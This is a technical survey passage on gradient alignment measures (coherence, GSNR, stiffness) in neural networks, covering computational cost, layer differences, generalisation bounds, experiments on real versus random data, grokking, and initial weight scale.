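*Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) describes the kernel as the network's measure of similarity, which can change during training. In very wide networks with a suitable initialisation and a very small learning rate, the kernel stays almost constant. In ordinary networks, a change in gradient alignment may come from the kernel, the prediction errors or both. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the decomposition to language models, with an extra factor that converts changes in raw outputs into changes in log-probabilities. For simplicity, it analyses only the first token of each response.

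### Cost and sampling error

A single per-example gradient for a network with 25 million parameters takes up about 100 megabytes, so storing 50,000 of them would take 5 terabytes. Fortunately, α does not require storing them. It needs only a running sum of the gradients and a running sum of their squared lengths, so the cost grows linearly with the number of examples. Mehta and colleagues use a similar identity for Ω:

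sum of gᵢ · gⱼ over pairs of different examples = ‖sum of gᵢ‖² − sum of ‖gᵢ‖²

Sign stiffness and gradient confusion require a separate dot product for each pair of examples, and 50,000 examples form about 1.25 billion pairs. Fort and colleagues used subsets of roughly 500 images for datasets with ten classes and 3,000 for those with 100. For cosine stiffness, we can scale every gradient to length 1 and then use the identity above to compute the sum of the cosines in linear time, although Mehta and colleagues, as well as Chatterjee and Zielinski, describe the computation as quadratic.

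Random projection reduces the storage needed to compare individual gradients. It multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which might shrink 25 million numbers to 8,192. This approximately preserves dot products, with a typical error of about 0.011 in the cosine of two nearly perpendicular gradients, so a cosine of 0.001 between two particular examples can't be detected. But the projection also preserves the squared length of the mean gradient to within about 1.6%, so α remains usable even when the individual cosines are tiny.

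Small samples introduce a bias. A sample of one example always has an α of 1, since a gradient agrees perfectly with itself. If all gradients have the same length, the expected value for a sample of m is

α + (1 − α) / m

where α is the value for the whole data distribution. Suppose this true value is 0.0004. A sample of 100 then gives about 0.0104 on average, 26 times too high, while a sample of 50,000 gives 0.00042. The corresponding m-coherences are about 1.04 and 21 for the same network, so m-coherences from samples of different sizes are not directly comparable. Averages over pairs of different examples do not have this bias.

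Batch normalisation makes each example's output depend on the rest of its batch, so the gradient of a single example is not well defined. One workaround is to normalise with stored averages instead of the current batch's statistics. Chatterjee and Zielinski used it in early work but found that the stored averages lag behind when the loss changes quickly, which greatly inflates coherence. This workaround also omits each example's effect on the other examples' losses through the batch statistics.

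They now measure the α of whole-batch gradients and convert it. For batches of k examples drawn independently,

α of batches = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

and solving for α gives an estimate for single examples. On a version of AlexNet without batch normalisation, where direct measurement is possible, the two methods gave virtually identical results. The formula is also a warning against treating batch gradients as if they came from single examples. With α = 0.0004 and batches of 256, the α of the batches is about 0.093, more than 200 times as high. Sankararaman and colleagues used batch gradients in their experiments, so their cosines are not comparable with per-example ones.

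*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) avoids per-example gradients by computing a kind of coherence from the loss curve. It defines this as the share of the available first-order decrease in loss that the optimiser achieved. The measure needs only the usual training logs, but it captures agreement between successive steps rather than between examples.

### Differences between layers

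The α of a whole network is an average of the α values of its layers, or of its individual parameters, weighted by each part's share of the mean squared gradient length. In the "real" toy set, the common weight has an α of 1 and accounts for half of the squared length. The private weights have an α of 1/4 and account for the other half, so the average is again 5/8.

A layer with short gradients can therefore memorise without much effect on whole-network m-coherence. If a layer with 10% of the squared gradient length has an m-coherence of 1 and the rest of the network has 44, the whole network has 39.7. Since later layers build on the output of earlier ones, a single layer that fits each example separately may be enough for the whole network to memorise. Chatterjee and Zielinski saw this pattern in AlexNet trained on random images, where whole-network m-coherence reached 40 but the first layer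 stayed near 1.

The average can also change while the values being averaged stay constant. In the two-layer version of the toy problem, the α of every weight is constant, and m-coherence rises only because the common weights account for a growing share of the squared gradient length.

Layer differences also mean that the popular shortcut of computing gradients only for the last layer can give a misleading picture of the whole network. Last-layer gradients take little compute because each is just the prediction error multiplied by the activations h. In a small convolutional classifier of news articles, Yeh and colleagues measured average cosines between test examples of 0.035, 0.075, 0.21 and 0.23 from the first layer to the last. They then used gradient dot products to find the training examples that most helped each test article, removed them and retrained, which should lower the average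 score for the correct class. The score fell by 0.077 when they used first-layer gradients, by 0.065 with all layers and by only 0.016 with the last layer.

Yeh and colleagues attribute the difference to cancellation, where many examples have large gradients for the same parameters but in conflicting directions, so the parameters hardly move. The network's 102 bias parameters, constants added to each neuron's input, were an extreme case. Over training, their per-example gradient lengths added up to about 627,000, more than the 559,000 for the weights, but the biases moved only about a sixth as far as the weights. Including the biases in the all-layer calculation reduced the fall from 0.065 to 0.036.

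Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute this explanation. They fine-tuned four language models on tasks with deliberately corrupted data, removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest influence scores, and retrained. A layer's degree of cancellation had little or no correlation with accuracy after retraining. The last layer was usually the worst choice, as Yeh and colleagues had found, but in the larger models the early and middle attention layers generally did better than the first. For Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layer beat removing examples at random.

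Part of the last layer's weakness came from averaging the scores over validation examples, which lets a few large values dominate. Vitel and Chhabra instead counted how often an example ranked near the bottom. On Mistral 7B, this moved dot products of last-layer gradients from 12th to first place among the combinations of layer and method they tested.

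## Deriving the generalisation gap from gradient agreement

Coherence and GSNR measure gradient agreement at one moment in training, but the generalisation gap results from the whole run. A theory connecting them has to work out how agreement at each step affects the loss on unseen data. Chatterjee and Zielinski derived an upper bound on the gap, and Liu and colleagues estimated how much of a single step's benefit carries over to new data. The two results behave very differently at the levels of agreement found in real networks. Below, n is the number of training examples, and m is still the size of the sample used to measure coherence.

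### Two training runs that differ in one example

Suppose two copies of a network start from the same parameters and train on the same sequence of batches, except that the second copy's training set has a fresh example z′ in place of one example z. The expected generalisation gap equals the expected amount by which the second copy's loss on z exceeds the first copy's, by the swapping argument behind stability. Chatterjee and Zielinski bound this difference using the method of Hardt and colleagues, which tracks the distance δ between the two sets of parameters.

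The proof uses two constants. No per-example gradient is longer than L, so two copies at distance δ differ in loss by at most Lδ on any example. The constant β limits how fast gradients change, so that moving the parameters by δ changes any gradient by at most βδ. The argument then has four steps:

1. When a batch does not contain the swapped example, both copies average the gradients of the same examples, but at slightly different parameters. The averages differ by at most βδ, so δ grows by a factor of at most 1 + ηβ.
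2. When a batch of b examples does contain the swapped example, the distance grows by up to (η/b) × ‖g − g′‖ more, where g and g′ are the gradients on z and z′. A random batch contains it with probability b/n, so the expected extra growth per step is at most (η/n) times the expected distance between the two gradients. The batch size cancels, which is why the theorem covers full-batch and stochastic gradient descent alike.
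3. For two independently drawn examples, the mean of ‖g − g′‖² is twice the mean squared gradient length minus twice ‖ḡ‖². By the definition of α, this equals 2(1 − α) times the mean squared length. The mean distance is therefore at most L√(2(1 − α)).
4. Whatever distance a step adds can grow by a factor of 1 + ηβ at every later step. Adding up all these contributions and multiplying by L turns the final distance into a difference in loss.

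For a run of T steps, the result is

|expected gap| ≤ (L²/n) × sum over t of [ηₜ × √(2(1 − αₜ)) × (1 + ηₜ₊₁β) × … × (1 + η_Tβ)]

where αₜ is the coherence at the parameters from which step t starts. The limit is zero if all gradients are identical throughout training. It also shrinks with more training examples or fewer steps.

Early coherence matters most because early differences have the most time to grow. With η = 0.1, β = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, a difference that arises in the first step can grow about 21,000-fold by the end, while one from the last step does not grow. If α is constant, the first 100 steps account for 63% of the sum.

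Step 3 is weak because it treats z as if it were as new to the network as z′. That is true at the start, but the first copy then trains on z. Once it has memorised z, its gradient on z is close to zero, while its gradient on z′ may be large, no matter how well the gradients of unseen examples agree with one another. Chatterjee and Zielinski apply step 3 throughout training without allowing for this, so the argument is more convincing early in training than after the network has begun to memorise.

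### The theorem with measured values

On ImageNet, Chatterjee and Zielinski measured a peak m-coherence of about 40 in a sample of 50,000 images. When they replaced the images with random pixels, m-coherence usually stayed below 5. These figures correspond to α = 0.0008 and α = 0.0001, which give coherence factors √(2(1 − α)) of 1.4136 and 1.4141. The factor for real images is only 0.035% lower than the factor for random pixels.

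In the example above, with L = 1 and 50,000 training examples, the theorem would limit the gap to 5.925 for the real data and 5.928 for the random data. After 2,000 steps instead of 1,000, both limits would exceed 120,000. Actual gaps differ far more between real and random data. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the gap in error was about 14 percentage points with real labels and 90 with random ones. For the coherence factor alone to produce that ratio, α would need to be about 0.975 on the real data.

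Chatterjee and Zielinski concede that the bound is "extremely loose" and useful only qualitatively. They attribute this to the constants and to α being an average over the whole network, and conjecture that using the coherence of individual layers would tighten the bound. But in a formula of this form, a layer's α would still have to be close to 1 to make much difference. The theorem supports the claim that more coherence allows a smaller gap, but it doesn't explain the size of the effect.

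### How much of one step carries over to new data

For a single step of full-batch gradient descent, Liu and colleagues defined the one-step generalisation ratio as the expected fall in test loss divided by the expected fall in training loss. The ratio is 1 if the step is expected to reduce both losses equally, and 0 if it is expected to leave test loss unchanged.

Consider a single parameter. Over the whole data distribution, let its gradient have mean μ and variance v, so that its GSNR is r = μ²/v. The average gradient over n training examples is μ + ε, where ε is sampling noise with mean zero and variance v/n. For a test set of the same size, the average is μ + ε′, with independent noise. A step of −η(μ + ε) then has these effects, to first order:

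- Training loss falls by η(μ + ε)², which is η(μ² + v/n) on average.
- Test loss falls by η(μ + ε)(μ + ε′), which is ημ² on average.

Training loss falls further because the step also follows the noise in the training set, which the test set does not share. Dividing the second average by the first gives

one-step generalisation ratio = μ² / (μ² + v/n) = nr / (nr + 1)

If r = 0.001, the mean gradient is about 3% of the standard deviation of the per-example gradients. If those gradients are roughly normally distributed, about 49% of the examples would move the parameter the wrong way. Yet with n = 10,000 the ratio is 10/11, so 91% of the improvement carries over to new data. With 1,000 examples it would be 50%, and with 100 it would be 9%.

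For a whole network, the ratio is

1 − (1/n) × weighted average of 1/(rⱼ + 1/n)

where rⱼ is the GSNR of parameter j and its weight is its share of the expected fall in training loss. Parameters with a low GSNR therefore do little harm if they contribute little to the fit.

If the sample is as large as the training set, the same ratio is approximately 1 − 1/(m-coherence), which is 97.5% for an m-coherence of 40, 80% for 5 and zero for 1. At realistic levels of agreement, this formula is much more sensitive than the stability theorem, in which α matters only when it is close to 1. A large nα is enough in this formula because averaging over many examples cancels most of the noise.

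The derivation assumes that the average training and test gradients have the same distribution. This holds at a random starting point, but training makes the parameters depend on the training set. Near the end of training, the training gradients may have almost vanished while the test gradients are still large. The assumption fails for random images. No network can be expected to do better than guessing on new ones, so once the test loss reaches the level of guessing, further steps cannot lower it on average. Yet the formula would give a ratio of up to 80% for an m-coherence of up to 5. So training gradients can agree on changes that don't improve performance on new data.

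Liu and colleagues checked the formula on MNIST with a small convolutional network and a learning rate of 0.001. They varied three things:

- the size of the training set, from 1,000 to 15,000 images
- the probability of randomising each label, from 0 to 0.5
- the width of the network, from 6 to 20 channels in the first layer

For each setting, Liu and colleagues trained on 10 different training sets and compared the ratio of the actual falls in loss with the ratio computed from the gradients. The two were nearly equal across the settings early in training. They differed more later, but were still highly correlated after 2,500 passes over the data. On CIFAR-10 they matched less closely even at the start, which Liu and colleagues attribute to batch normalisation, but the correlation was strong until training began to converge.

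These results support the derivation for early training. The later correlation is harder to interpret because the formula includes the size of the training set, which varied 15-fold. Some correlation would therefore arise even if GSNR were the same in every setting.

The assumption also fails when the test data comes from a different source, such as sketches instead of photographs. The expected fall in test loss then depends on the dot product between the mean gradients of the two sources, which GSNR on the training data does not determine. *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters* (Michalkiewicz, Faraki et al., 2023) nevertheless uses the formula to motivate a training method for such cases. The method temporarily switches off the parts of the network with the highest GSNR so that the network learns features that are less dominant and may transfer better.

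### Bounds based on information

Another bound on the gap depends on how much information the trained parameters contain about individual training examples. If they contained none about a particular example, the network would do no better on that example than on unseen data. Researchers usually analyse a version of training that adds Gaussian noise to the parameters at every step, which hides some of each example's influence.

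Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, leave out one example and predict each step from the others. They call the error in the predicted gradient its incoherence. In the full-batch case, its average squared length is V/(n − 1)², where V is again the total variance of the per-example gradients. For a loss with a limited range, the bound on the expected gap is proportional to

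(range of the loss / n) × √(sum over t of ηₜ²Vₜ/sₜ²)

where sₜ² is the variance of the noise added to each parameter at step t. The gap is small if the left-out example's gradient is close to the average of the others, or if the noise is large enough to hide the difference.

Earlier bounds of this kind used the squared gradient length instead. In experiments on several datasets and networks, Negrea and colleagues found that squared incoherence was 100 to 10,000 times smaller, which made their bound much tighter. These small values don't show that the examples agreed closely, because incoherence in a batch of b examples includes a factor of 1/b, the left-out example's share of the update. Ordinary training is also a problem for the bound because it adds no Gaussian noise, and the bound grows without limit as the noise shrinks to zero.

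Later work models the randomness that comes from choosing batches. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) describes a bound by Wang and Mao (2024) that depends on how well the covariance of gradients over the training set matches their covariance over the whole data distribution. This differs from agreement between individual gradients, because the two covariances can match even if individual gradients have little in common.

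### Agreement over a whole run

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, derive a bound that needs no added noise. They study gradient flow, which is full-batch gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and add up the dot product of two examples' gradients over the whole run:

K(z, z′) = ∫ g(z) · g(z′) dt

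The final loss on any example z, whether or not it was in the training set, is its initial loss minus the average of K(z, zᵢ) over the training examples zᵢ. Apart from a constant factor, the main term of the bound has the same form as a classical result for kernel methods:

(1/n) × √(average of K over all pairs of training examples) × √(sum of K(zᵢ, zᵢ))

We can rewrite this expression in terms of coherence. The average of K(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs is the integral of ‖ḡ‖², which is the total fall F in training loss. If α is constant during training, the sum of K(zᵢ, zᵢ) is nF/α. The expression then simplifies to F/√(nα), the fall in training loss divided by the square root of the training set's m-coherence.

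The table compares the three formulas for a training set of 50,000 examples, assuming constant m-coherence.

| m-coherence | Coherence factor (Chatterjee and Zielinski) | Share of one step's improvement lost on new data (Liu and colleagues) | Main term of the bound, relative to the fall in training loss (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.4136 | 2.5% | 16% |
| 5 | 1.4141 | 20% | 45% |
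| 1 | 1.4142 | 100% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues' bound covers a whole training run and is still sensitive to realistic levels of coherence, but its additional error term relies on stability estimates that can grow exponentially with training time when the loss is not convex, as in deep networks. For a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10, the main term correlated well with the actual gap. This correlation is fairly weak evidence, because the main term accumulates during training and the gap usually grows too.

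### Good generalisation with low alignment

In all these results, gradient agreement implies good generalisation, but the converse does not hold. An untrained network has almost no generalisation gap, however little its gradients agree. Chatterjee and Zielinski also point out that a large enough training set can produce good generalisation despite low coherence.

Suppose the data consists of 1,250 equally common kinds of example, and that examples of the same kind are identical while those of different kinds have gradients at right angles. Then α is 1/1,250 = 0.0008, the same as the peak value on ImageNet. A training set of 50,000 contains about 40 examples of each kind, so removing one makes little difference to what the network learns. The chance that a new example belongs to a kind missing from the training set is about 4 in a billion billion. A network that fits the training data will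 therefore generalise almost perfectly, even though almost all pairs of gradients are at right angles.

Yang and Chaudhari (2025) analyse the case of two kinds of training example in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*. The network fails on new data only if all n training examples are of the same kind, so the gap shrinks in proportion to 2⁻ⁿ. With 20 examples, the chance of missing one kind is about 1 in 500,000. Information-based bounds shrink only as 1/n, far more slowly than the gap.

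To see how disagreement between gradients turns into a gap, Yang and Chaudhari measure how much the loss on an example rises when training leaves it out. Averaged over the training set, this rise approximates the generalisation gap. Under gradient flow, it changes at the rate

V/(n − 1) − c × (average rise)

The first term is the disagreement between the per-example gradients, which drives apart the runs with and without the example. The second describes how the remaining examples, shared by both runs, pull the losses back together. The contraction factor c measures the strength of this pull.

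In the toy problem with six weights, the shared component improves generalisation through both effects, without reducing the disagreement itself. At equal prediction error, V is the same in the "real" and "random" versions, because the gradient of the common weight has no variance. But in the "real" version the common feature makes the error shrink five times as fast, so the effect of disagreement has less time to build up. Over the whole run, disagreement adds 0.5 to the average rise in the "random" version but only 0.1 in the "real" one. Contraction then removes about 0.07 of that 0.1, leaving 0.03, while the full 0.5 remains in the "random" version because it has no contraction.

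Yang and Chaudhari also tested the equation on real networks. For a fully connected network that sorted MNIST digits into two classes, they estimated a test loss of 0.052, compared with an actual value of 0.045. For a convolutional network on a two-class version of CIFAR, the figures were 0.554 and 0.546. But computing c requires retraining the network with some examples left out, which already reveals most of what the equation is meant to predict. The close match shows that their numerical approximations work, but not that gradients from a single training run are enough to predict the gap.

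## Gradient alignment measured on real and random data

If agreement between gradients makes a network generalise, that agreement should be high when the training data contains patterns to learn and low when it does not. Zhang and colleagues showed that the same network can fit both kinds of data, so this prediction can be tested directly. Chatterjee and Zielinski ran a version of this test on ImageNet and measured coherence throughout training.

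### ResNet-50 on photographs and on noise

Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, once on the ImageNet photographs and once on a copy with Gaussian noise in place of every image. Both runs used plain stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate of 0.5 and batches of 4,096, without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation. Each time the training loss fell 1% below its previous low, they saved the network and measured m-coherence on 50,000 training images and on 50,000 test images.

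Both networks reached nearly perfect training accuracy, but only the one trained on photographs generalised.

| m-coherence (50,000 examples) | Photographs | Noise images |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | about 1 | about 1 |
| Peak | about 40, within the first few passes over the data | usually below 5 |
| While most of the learning happens | about 20 | about 2 to 3 |
| End of training | about 1 | about 1 |

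The difference is large and in the direction the theory predicts, but it is harder to tell which examples' gradients agree. A peak m-coherence of 40 corresponds to an average cosine of only about 0.0008 in the ImageNet test sample, which has 50 images from each of 1,000 classes. That could come from faint agreement among all 50,000 images or from strong agreement within each class. If the cosine were 0.8 between images of the same class and zero between classes, m-coherence would be 1 + 49 × 0.8, or about 40.

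Differences in gradient length do not seem to explain the result. In another experiment, which used random labels instead of noise images, Chatterjee and Zielinski scaled every batch gradient to length 1 during both training and measurement. Coherence was still much higher on the real data.

They also fitted a straight line to 100 points scattered around y = 2x + 3, varying the amount of noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, each example helped 40 others. When it was 10, each helped at most 5. However, a line has only two parameters and cannot memorise 100 points, so low coherence does not imply a large generalisation gap here.

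Photographs and noise differ in many ways besides the agreement of their gradients. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* describes a more controlled experiment, which displaced a group of inputs from the rest of the data by the same distance, either all in one direction or each in a random direction. At the "edge of stability", a phase of training in which the loss surface is about as sharply curved as the learning rate allows, the group had an advantage when its members shared a direction, but the advantage collapsed when the directions were random. If only gradient length mattered, there would be no difference, so this is good evidence that alignment affects which examples shape training, though the experiment did not measure generalisation.

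### High alignment on random data

The results were much less clear for AlexNet, an older and shallower image classifier. When Chatterjee and Zielinski trained it on the noise images, m-coherence reached 40, the same as ResNet-50's peak on photographs, so each example apparently helped dozens of others even as the network memorised noise. AlexNet's m-coherence on photographs still peaked more than twice as high and much earlier in training.

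In *Making Coherence Out of Nothing At All*, Chatterjee reported m-coherence values in the hundreds for ResNet and Inception networks on ImageNet with random labels. The value should be close to 1 if a network fits each randomly labelled example independently. Carbonnelle quotes the paper's conclusion that the connection between alignment and generalisation "is complicated".

Those values are probably too high, because the measurements relied on the stored batch-normalisation averages that Chatterjee and Zielinski later found to inflate coherence. Using a newer method, they describe the rise in coherence on random data as small for ResNet-50 and large for AlexNet. The stored averages cannot explain the AlexNet result, because the AlexNet they used has no batch normalisation.

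A plausible explanation for the alignment under random labels is that the images are still photographs, so they share edges, textures and shapes unrelated to the labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* found that networks first trained on random labels later learned a new task faster than networks trained from scratch, even after allowing for simple effects such as the scale of the weights. The networks had evidently learned something common to the images. Gradients can therefore align because of a real pattern in the images that does not help with the task.

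Noise images have no such patterns, so Chatterjee and Zielinski looked at AlexNet layer by layer. In the first layer, m-coherence was close to 1 on noise but not on photographs. In the next few layers it was much lower on noise than on photographs, while the fully connected layers near the output had similar values on both datasets. The difference in the first layer remained when they used all 1.28 million training images. They concluded that the first layer plays an important part in memorisation. This is plausible because its weights multiply the pixels directly, and random pixels produce gradients for those weights that point in unrelated directions.

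The two-neuron toy network shows how m-coherence can be above 1 for a whole network even when the examples share nothing in its first layer. On the "random" toy set, each example changes a separate set of first-layer weights, so m-coherence there is 1. Once those weights have started to fit the examples, every example benefits from larger output weights, and m-coherence in the second layer is 4, the maximum. If all weights start at 0.01, m-coherence for the whole network starts at 2.5 and settles at about 1.6, but the held-out prediction ends at only about −0.02, when the label is −1. Dot products and stiffness computed over the whole gradient would also overstate how much the examples agree.

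Chatterjee and Zielinski examined the layers after seeing the whole-network result and then attributed the apparent contradiction to the measure, so their explanation defends the theory more than it tests it. They may be right, since the near-1 value appeared only on noise and in the layer where one would expect it. But networks have many layers, and if a single incoherent layer is enough to explain memorisation, almost any result can be made to fit the theory. A proper test would require researchers to predict in advance which layer will have low coherence and how low it will be.

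The explanation makes testable predictions. Freezing AlexNet's first layer at its random initial weights would force the network to memorise the noise in a later layer, where coherence should then drop. When photographs have random labels, memorisation should probably also happen later in the network, because the early layers can still learn real image structure. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* describes specialisation in later layers, but does not measure it with per-example gradients.

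Measuring coherence in one layer is not enough either. In the two-neuron network, the output weights of the memorising neuron and the useful neuron both have perfect coherence, because the neurons differ only in the layer below. Chatterjee and Zielinski leave open how to design a measure that accounts for the connections between layers.

Liu and colleagues found a clearer separation with GSNR when they trained a simple network and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR images with real and random labels. With real labels, the average GSNR over all parameters rose early in training and stayed high. With random labels, it stayed low throughout, although the training loss went to zero in both cases. Even with real labels, the share of examples whose gradients had the same sign for a given parameter rose only from about 50%, the level expected by chance, to about 56% in the simple network.

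Chatterjee and Zielinski note that Liu and colleagues' result conflicts with their own finding that alignment can also rise on random data. The two groups used different datasets, networks and averaging methods. Chatterjee and Zielinski's α gives more weight to parameters with large gradients, while Liu and colleagues counted every parameter equally. It isn't clear which of these differences matters.

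### The rise and fall of alignment during training

Across several networks and datasets, Chatterjee and Zielinski found that m-coherence started low, rose to a peak and fell back to about 1. In addition to their ImageNet experiments, they trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and a network with one hidden layer on MNIST. Real and random data showed the same broad pattern, so they attribute it to optimisation, not generalisation. Only the height of the peak is informative. In a fully connected network on MNIST, coherence can instead start high because the patterns are so easy to find.

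In AlexNet's first training steps, each example helped thousands of others in a sample of 50,000, even when the data was pure noise. This lasted until the loss fell to about 6.9 (ln 1,000), the loss of a network that gives all 1,000 classes equal probability. The loss can start higher if the initial weights make the network confident in arbitrary answers, and the gradients of all the examples then push it to be less confident. The test loss fell along with the training loss during this brief phase, which fits well with the theory that a change helping almost every training example carries over to new data.

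Coherence later falls because the gradients of fitted examples shrink. If 95% of the gradients vanish, an m-coherence of 40 drops to 2, even if the remaining gradients agree with each other as well as before.

The rise has at least two possible explanations. The network may build features that make different examples' gradients more alike, or parameters whose gradients are already similar across examples may come to dominate the gradient. Liu and colleagues tested the first possibility with a network of 20 hidden neurons, trained on 200 examples to multiply two numbers. With normal training, the average GSNR of the second-layer weights rose considerably. When they froze the first layer, so that the hidden neurons could not change, GSNR fell at the start and stayed low. In four of the five hidden neurons they list from the normal run, the correlation between the neuron's output and the target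 rose from between −0.33 and 0.11 to between 0.40 and 0.53 by the time GSNR peaked.

This is good evidence that learning features can raise alignment. Liu and colleagues go further and contrast deep networks with shallow models such as logistic regression, where they say GSNR falls throughout training. That is not true of every shallow model. Chatterjee and Zielinski give the example of predicting y as w × x from two data points, (2, 3) and (1, 9), with a single parameter w:

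| w | Gradient on (2, 3) | Gradient on (1, 9) | α | GSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −30 | −15 | 0.9 | 9 |
| −1 | −10 | −10 | 1 | infinite |
| 1 | −2 | −8 | 0.74 | 2.8 |
| 3 (best fit) | 6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

If training starts at w = −6, both measures rise and then fall, although the model has no features to learn. They rise at first only because the two gradients become closer in length. A rise in alignment therefore does not prove that a network has learned something about its data.

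### Stiffness within and between classes

Fort and colleagues measured gradient agreement separately within and between classes, mostly in small networks trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

In a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, a gradient step on one image at first helped only other images of the same class, possibly because they shared crude features such as overall brightness. As training went on, stiffness stayed high within classes and also rose between them, which suggests that the network was learning features useful to several classes. Once overfitting set in, both kinds of stiffness fell towards zero, so a step on one image no longer reliably helped even images of the same class.

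Fort and colleagues found much the same pattern whether they compared two training images, two validation images (kept out of training) or one of each. The decline is more informative than the fall in m-coherence because it also appeared between validation images, and because cosine stiffness ignores gradient length, so shorter gradients cannot lower it directly. But the decline came late in training, when a network is both overfitting and running out of examples to fit. Chatterjee and Zielinski found that alignment falls on any kind of data, so it is risky to attribute the decline to overfitting alone.

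On CIFAR-100, stiffness also reflected similarities that were not in the training labels. The dataset's 100 classes are grouped into 20 super-classes of five related classes each. Fort and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on the 100 individual classes until it reached about 60% test accuracy. Gradients aligned most between images of the same class, but they also aligned more than average between images from different classes in the same super-class. The alignment also showed a rougher division between living and non-living things. All of these effects tended towards zero with longer training.

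Fort and colleagues also measured how far apart two images can be before their average stiffness drops to zero, defining distance as 1 minus the cosine between the images' pixel vectors. This cutoff distance was shorter at higher learning rates, even after they accounted for the stage of training and the training loss. Larger steps therefore led to functions in which each example affected a smaller neighbourhood. This is hard to reconcile with any simple rule that more agreement means better generalisation, since practitioners often find that a fairly large learning rate improves test accuracy.

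### Fluid simulators and language models

The more recent paper *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* measures gradient agreement outside image classification. It examines networks that predict a fluid's next state from its current one and can then use their own predictions as input. The equations of fluid flow do not change over time, so a network that had learned them should be able to apply what it learns from one moment to any other. Amarel and colleagues tested this in two common architectures, a convolutional UNet and a vision transformer.

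In both, the gradient from one moment mainly affected predictions at nearby moments in flows with the same type of starting conditions, and had almost no effect on flows of other types. The pattern persisted throughout training and also appeared with losses that measured conservation of mass or energy. The researchers conclude that the networks had learned to interpolate between similar states and had not learned the underlying equations. The networks still had low single-step test error, which is possible when the training data contains states close to the test states.

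The measure may understate agreement. It is a dot product of gradients, rescaled to shrink the parameter directions to which the network's outputs are most sensitive. Examples often share those directions. In the extreme case, where the examples used for the rescaling have linearly independent output gradients and there is no damping, the rescaled overlap between two examples is zero even if their ordinary cosine is 0.5. The measurements were not at this extreme, because nearby moments did overlap, but ordinary dot products might have shown more agreement between distant moments.

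A different problem in language models is that the gradients of two examples can agree because the examples share a format. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of format from that of content. The study put benchmark questions into different answer formats to make 35 datasets, and computed gradients for 64 examples from each. It left out the parameters that represent individual words, so that gradients would not agree only because the answers used the same vocabulary.

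They then averaged the gradient cosines between examples from two datasets and corrected the result for noise within each dataset. Suppose the average cosine is 0.02 between datasets A and B, 0.04 within A and 0.09 within B. Dividing 0.02 by √(0.04 × 0.09) = 0.06 gives 0.33, an estimate of how closely the datasets' underlying gradient directions align. They found that format mattered more than subject matter. High alignment between two sets of questions may therefore mean only that the model should answer both in the same style.

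Large models also make gradients harder to compare. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) compared the gradients of definitions with those of questions about the defined terms. Comparing all pairs of examples would have been preferable, but for models with more than a billion parameters, an 80-gigabyte graphics processor could hold only a few gradients at once. This memory limit rules out computing a full table of cosines, though m-coherence can still be computed.

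### Delayed generalisation

In delayed generalisation, or "grokking", a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. Researchers have seen this in small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic. The generalisation gap stays large for a long time and then shrinks, which seems to conflict with Chatterjee and Zielinski's prediction that the gap cannot shrink if the learning rate is small enough. They say that a violation in practice would reveal a limitation of their theory.

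Weight decay, which many grokking experiments use, may explain part of the conflict. Chatterjee and Zielinski describe it as a background force that pulls every parameter towards zero unless enough examples counteract it. Their "real" toy dataset shows how this could delay generalisation. Suppose the model starts with the memorising weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), which fit the training data perfectly. All the gradients are zero, so plain gradient descent stays there, with a held-out loss of 0.5.

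With a little weight decay, the private weights shrink. This creates small errors on the training examples, whose gradients push the common weight up four times as hard as each private weight. The model slowly moves towards the solution that gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.001, the held-out loss is 0.12 after 10,000 steps and 0.021 after 50,000, while the training loss stays below one millionth.

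Summing gradients can thus favour shared patterns even after a network has memorised its training data, as long as something keeps pushing the training errors away from zero. But m-coherence would not reveal the change. It stays at 2.5 throughout the drift, and cosine stiffness stays at 0.5, if we leave out the weight decay term, which is the same for every example. Unlike this linear model, deep networks can also change their features during the delay, so their alignment need not stay constant.

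## Using alignment to compare networks and decide when to stop training

The training data is usually fixed, and practitioners must choose between networks or between different moments in one training run. They normally do this by measuring accuracy on a validation set of labelled examples, which then can't be used for training. A measure computed on the training examples alone would free those examples for training if it could rank networks by test accuracy or identify the best time to stop.

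### The scale of the initial weights

Mehta and colleagues found that increasing the scale of a network's initial first-layer weights can take it from fairly good generalisation to pure memorisation. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs. Each hidden neuron computed the sine of its weighted input. They drew the first layer's initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and varied only σ. As σ grew, test accuracy fell to chance, although training accuracy still reached 100%.

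The cause seems to lie in the hidden activations. For two images whose pixel vectors are a distance d apart, the expected dot product of their activations at the start of training is at most

number of hidden neurons × exp(−σ²d²/2)

The bound holds for two images with non-negative pixel values. It fails for an input and its exact negative, although the paper states it for any two inputs. With d = 10, the exponential factor is 0.61 for σ = 0.1 and about 2 × 10⁻²² for σ = 1. At the larger scale, the activations for any two different images are nearly at right angles. So are their last-layer gradients, because the dot product of the gradients is proportional to that of the activations. Training changes this very little, since the gradients are tiny compared with the weights and the first layer hardly moves.

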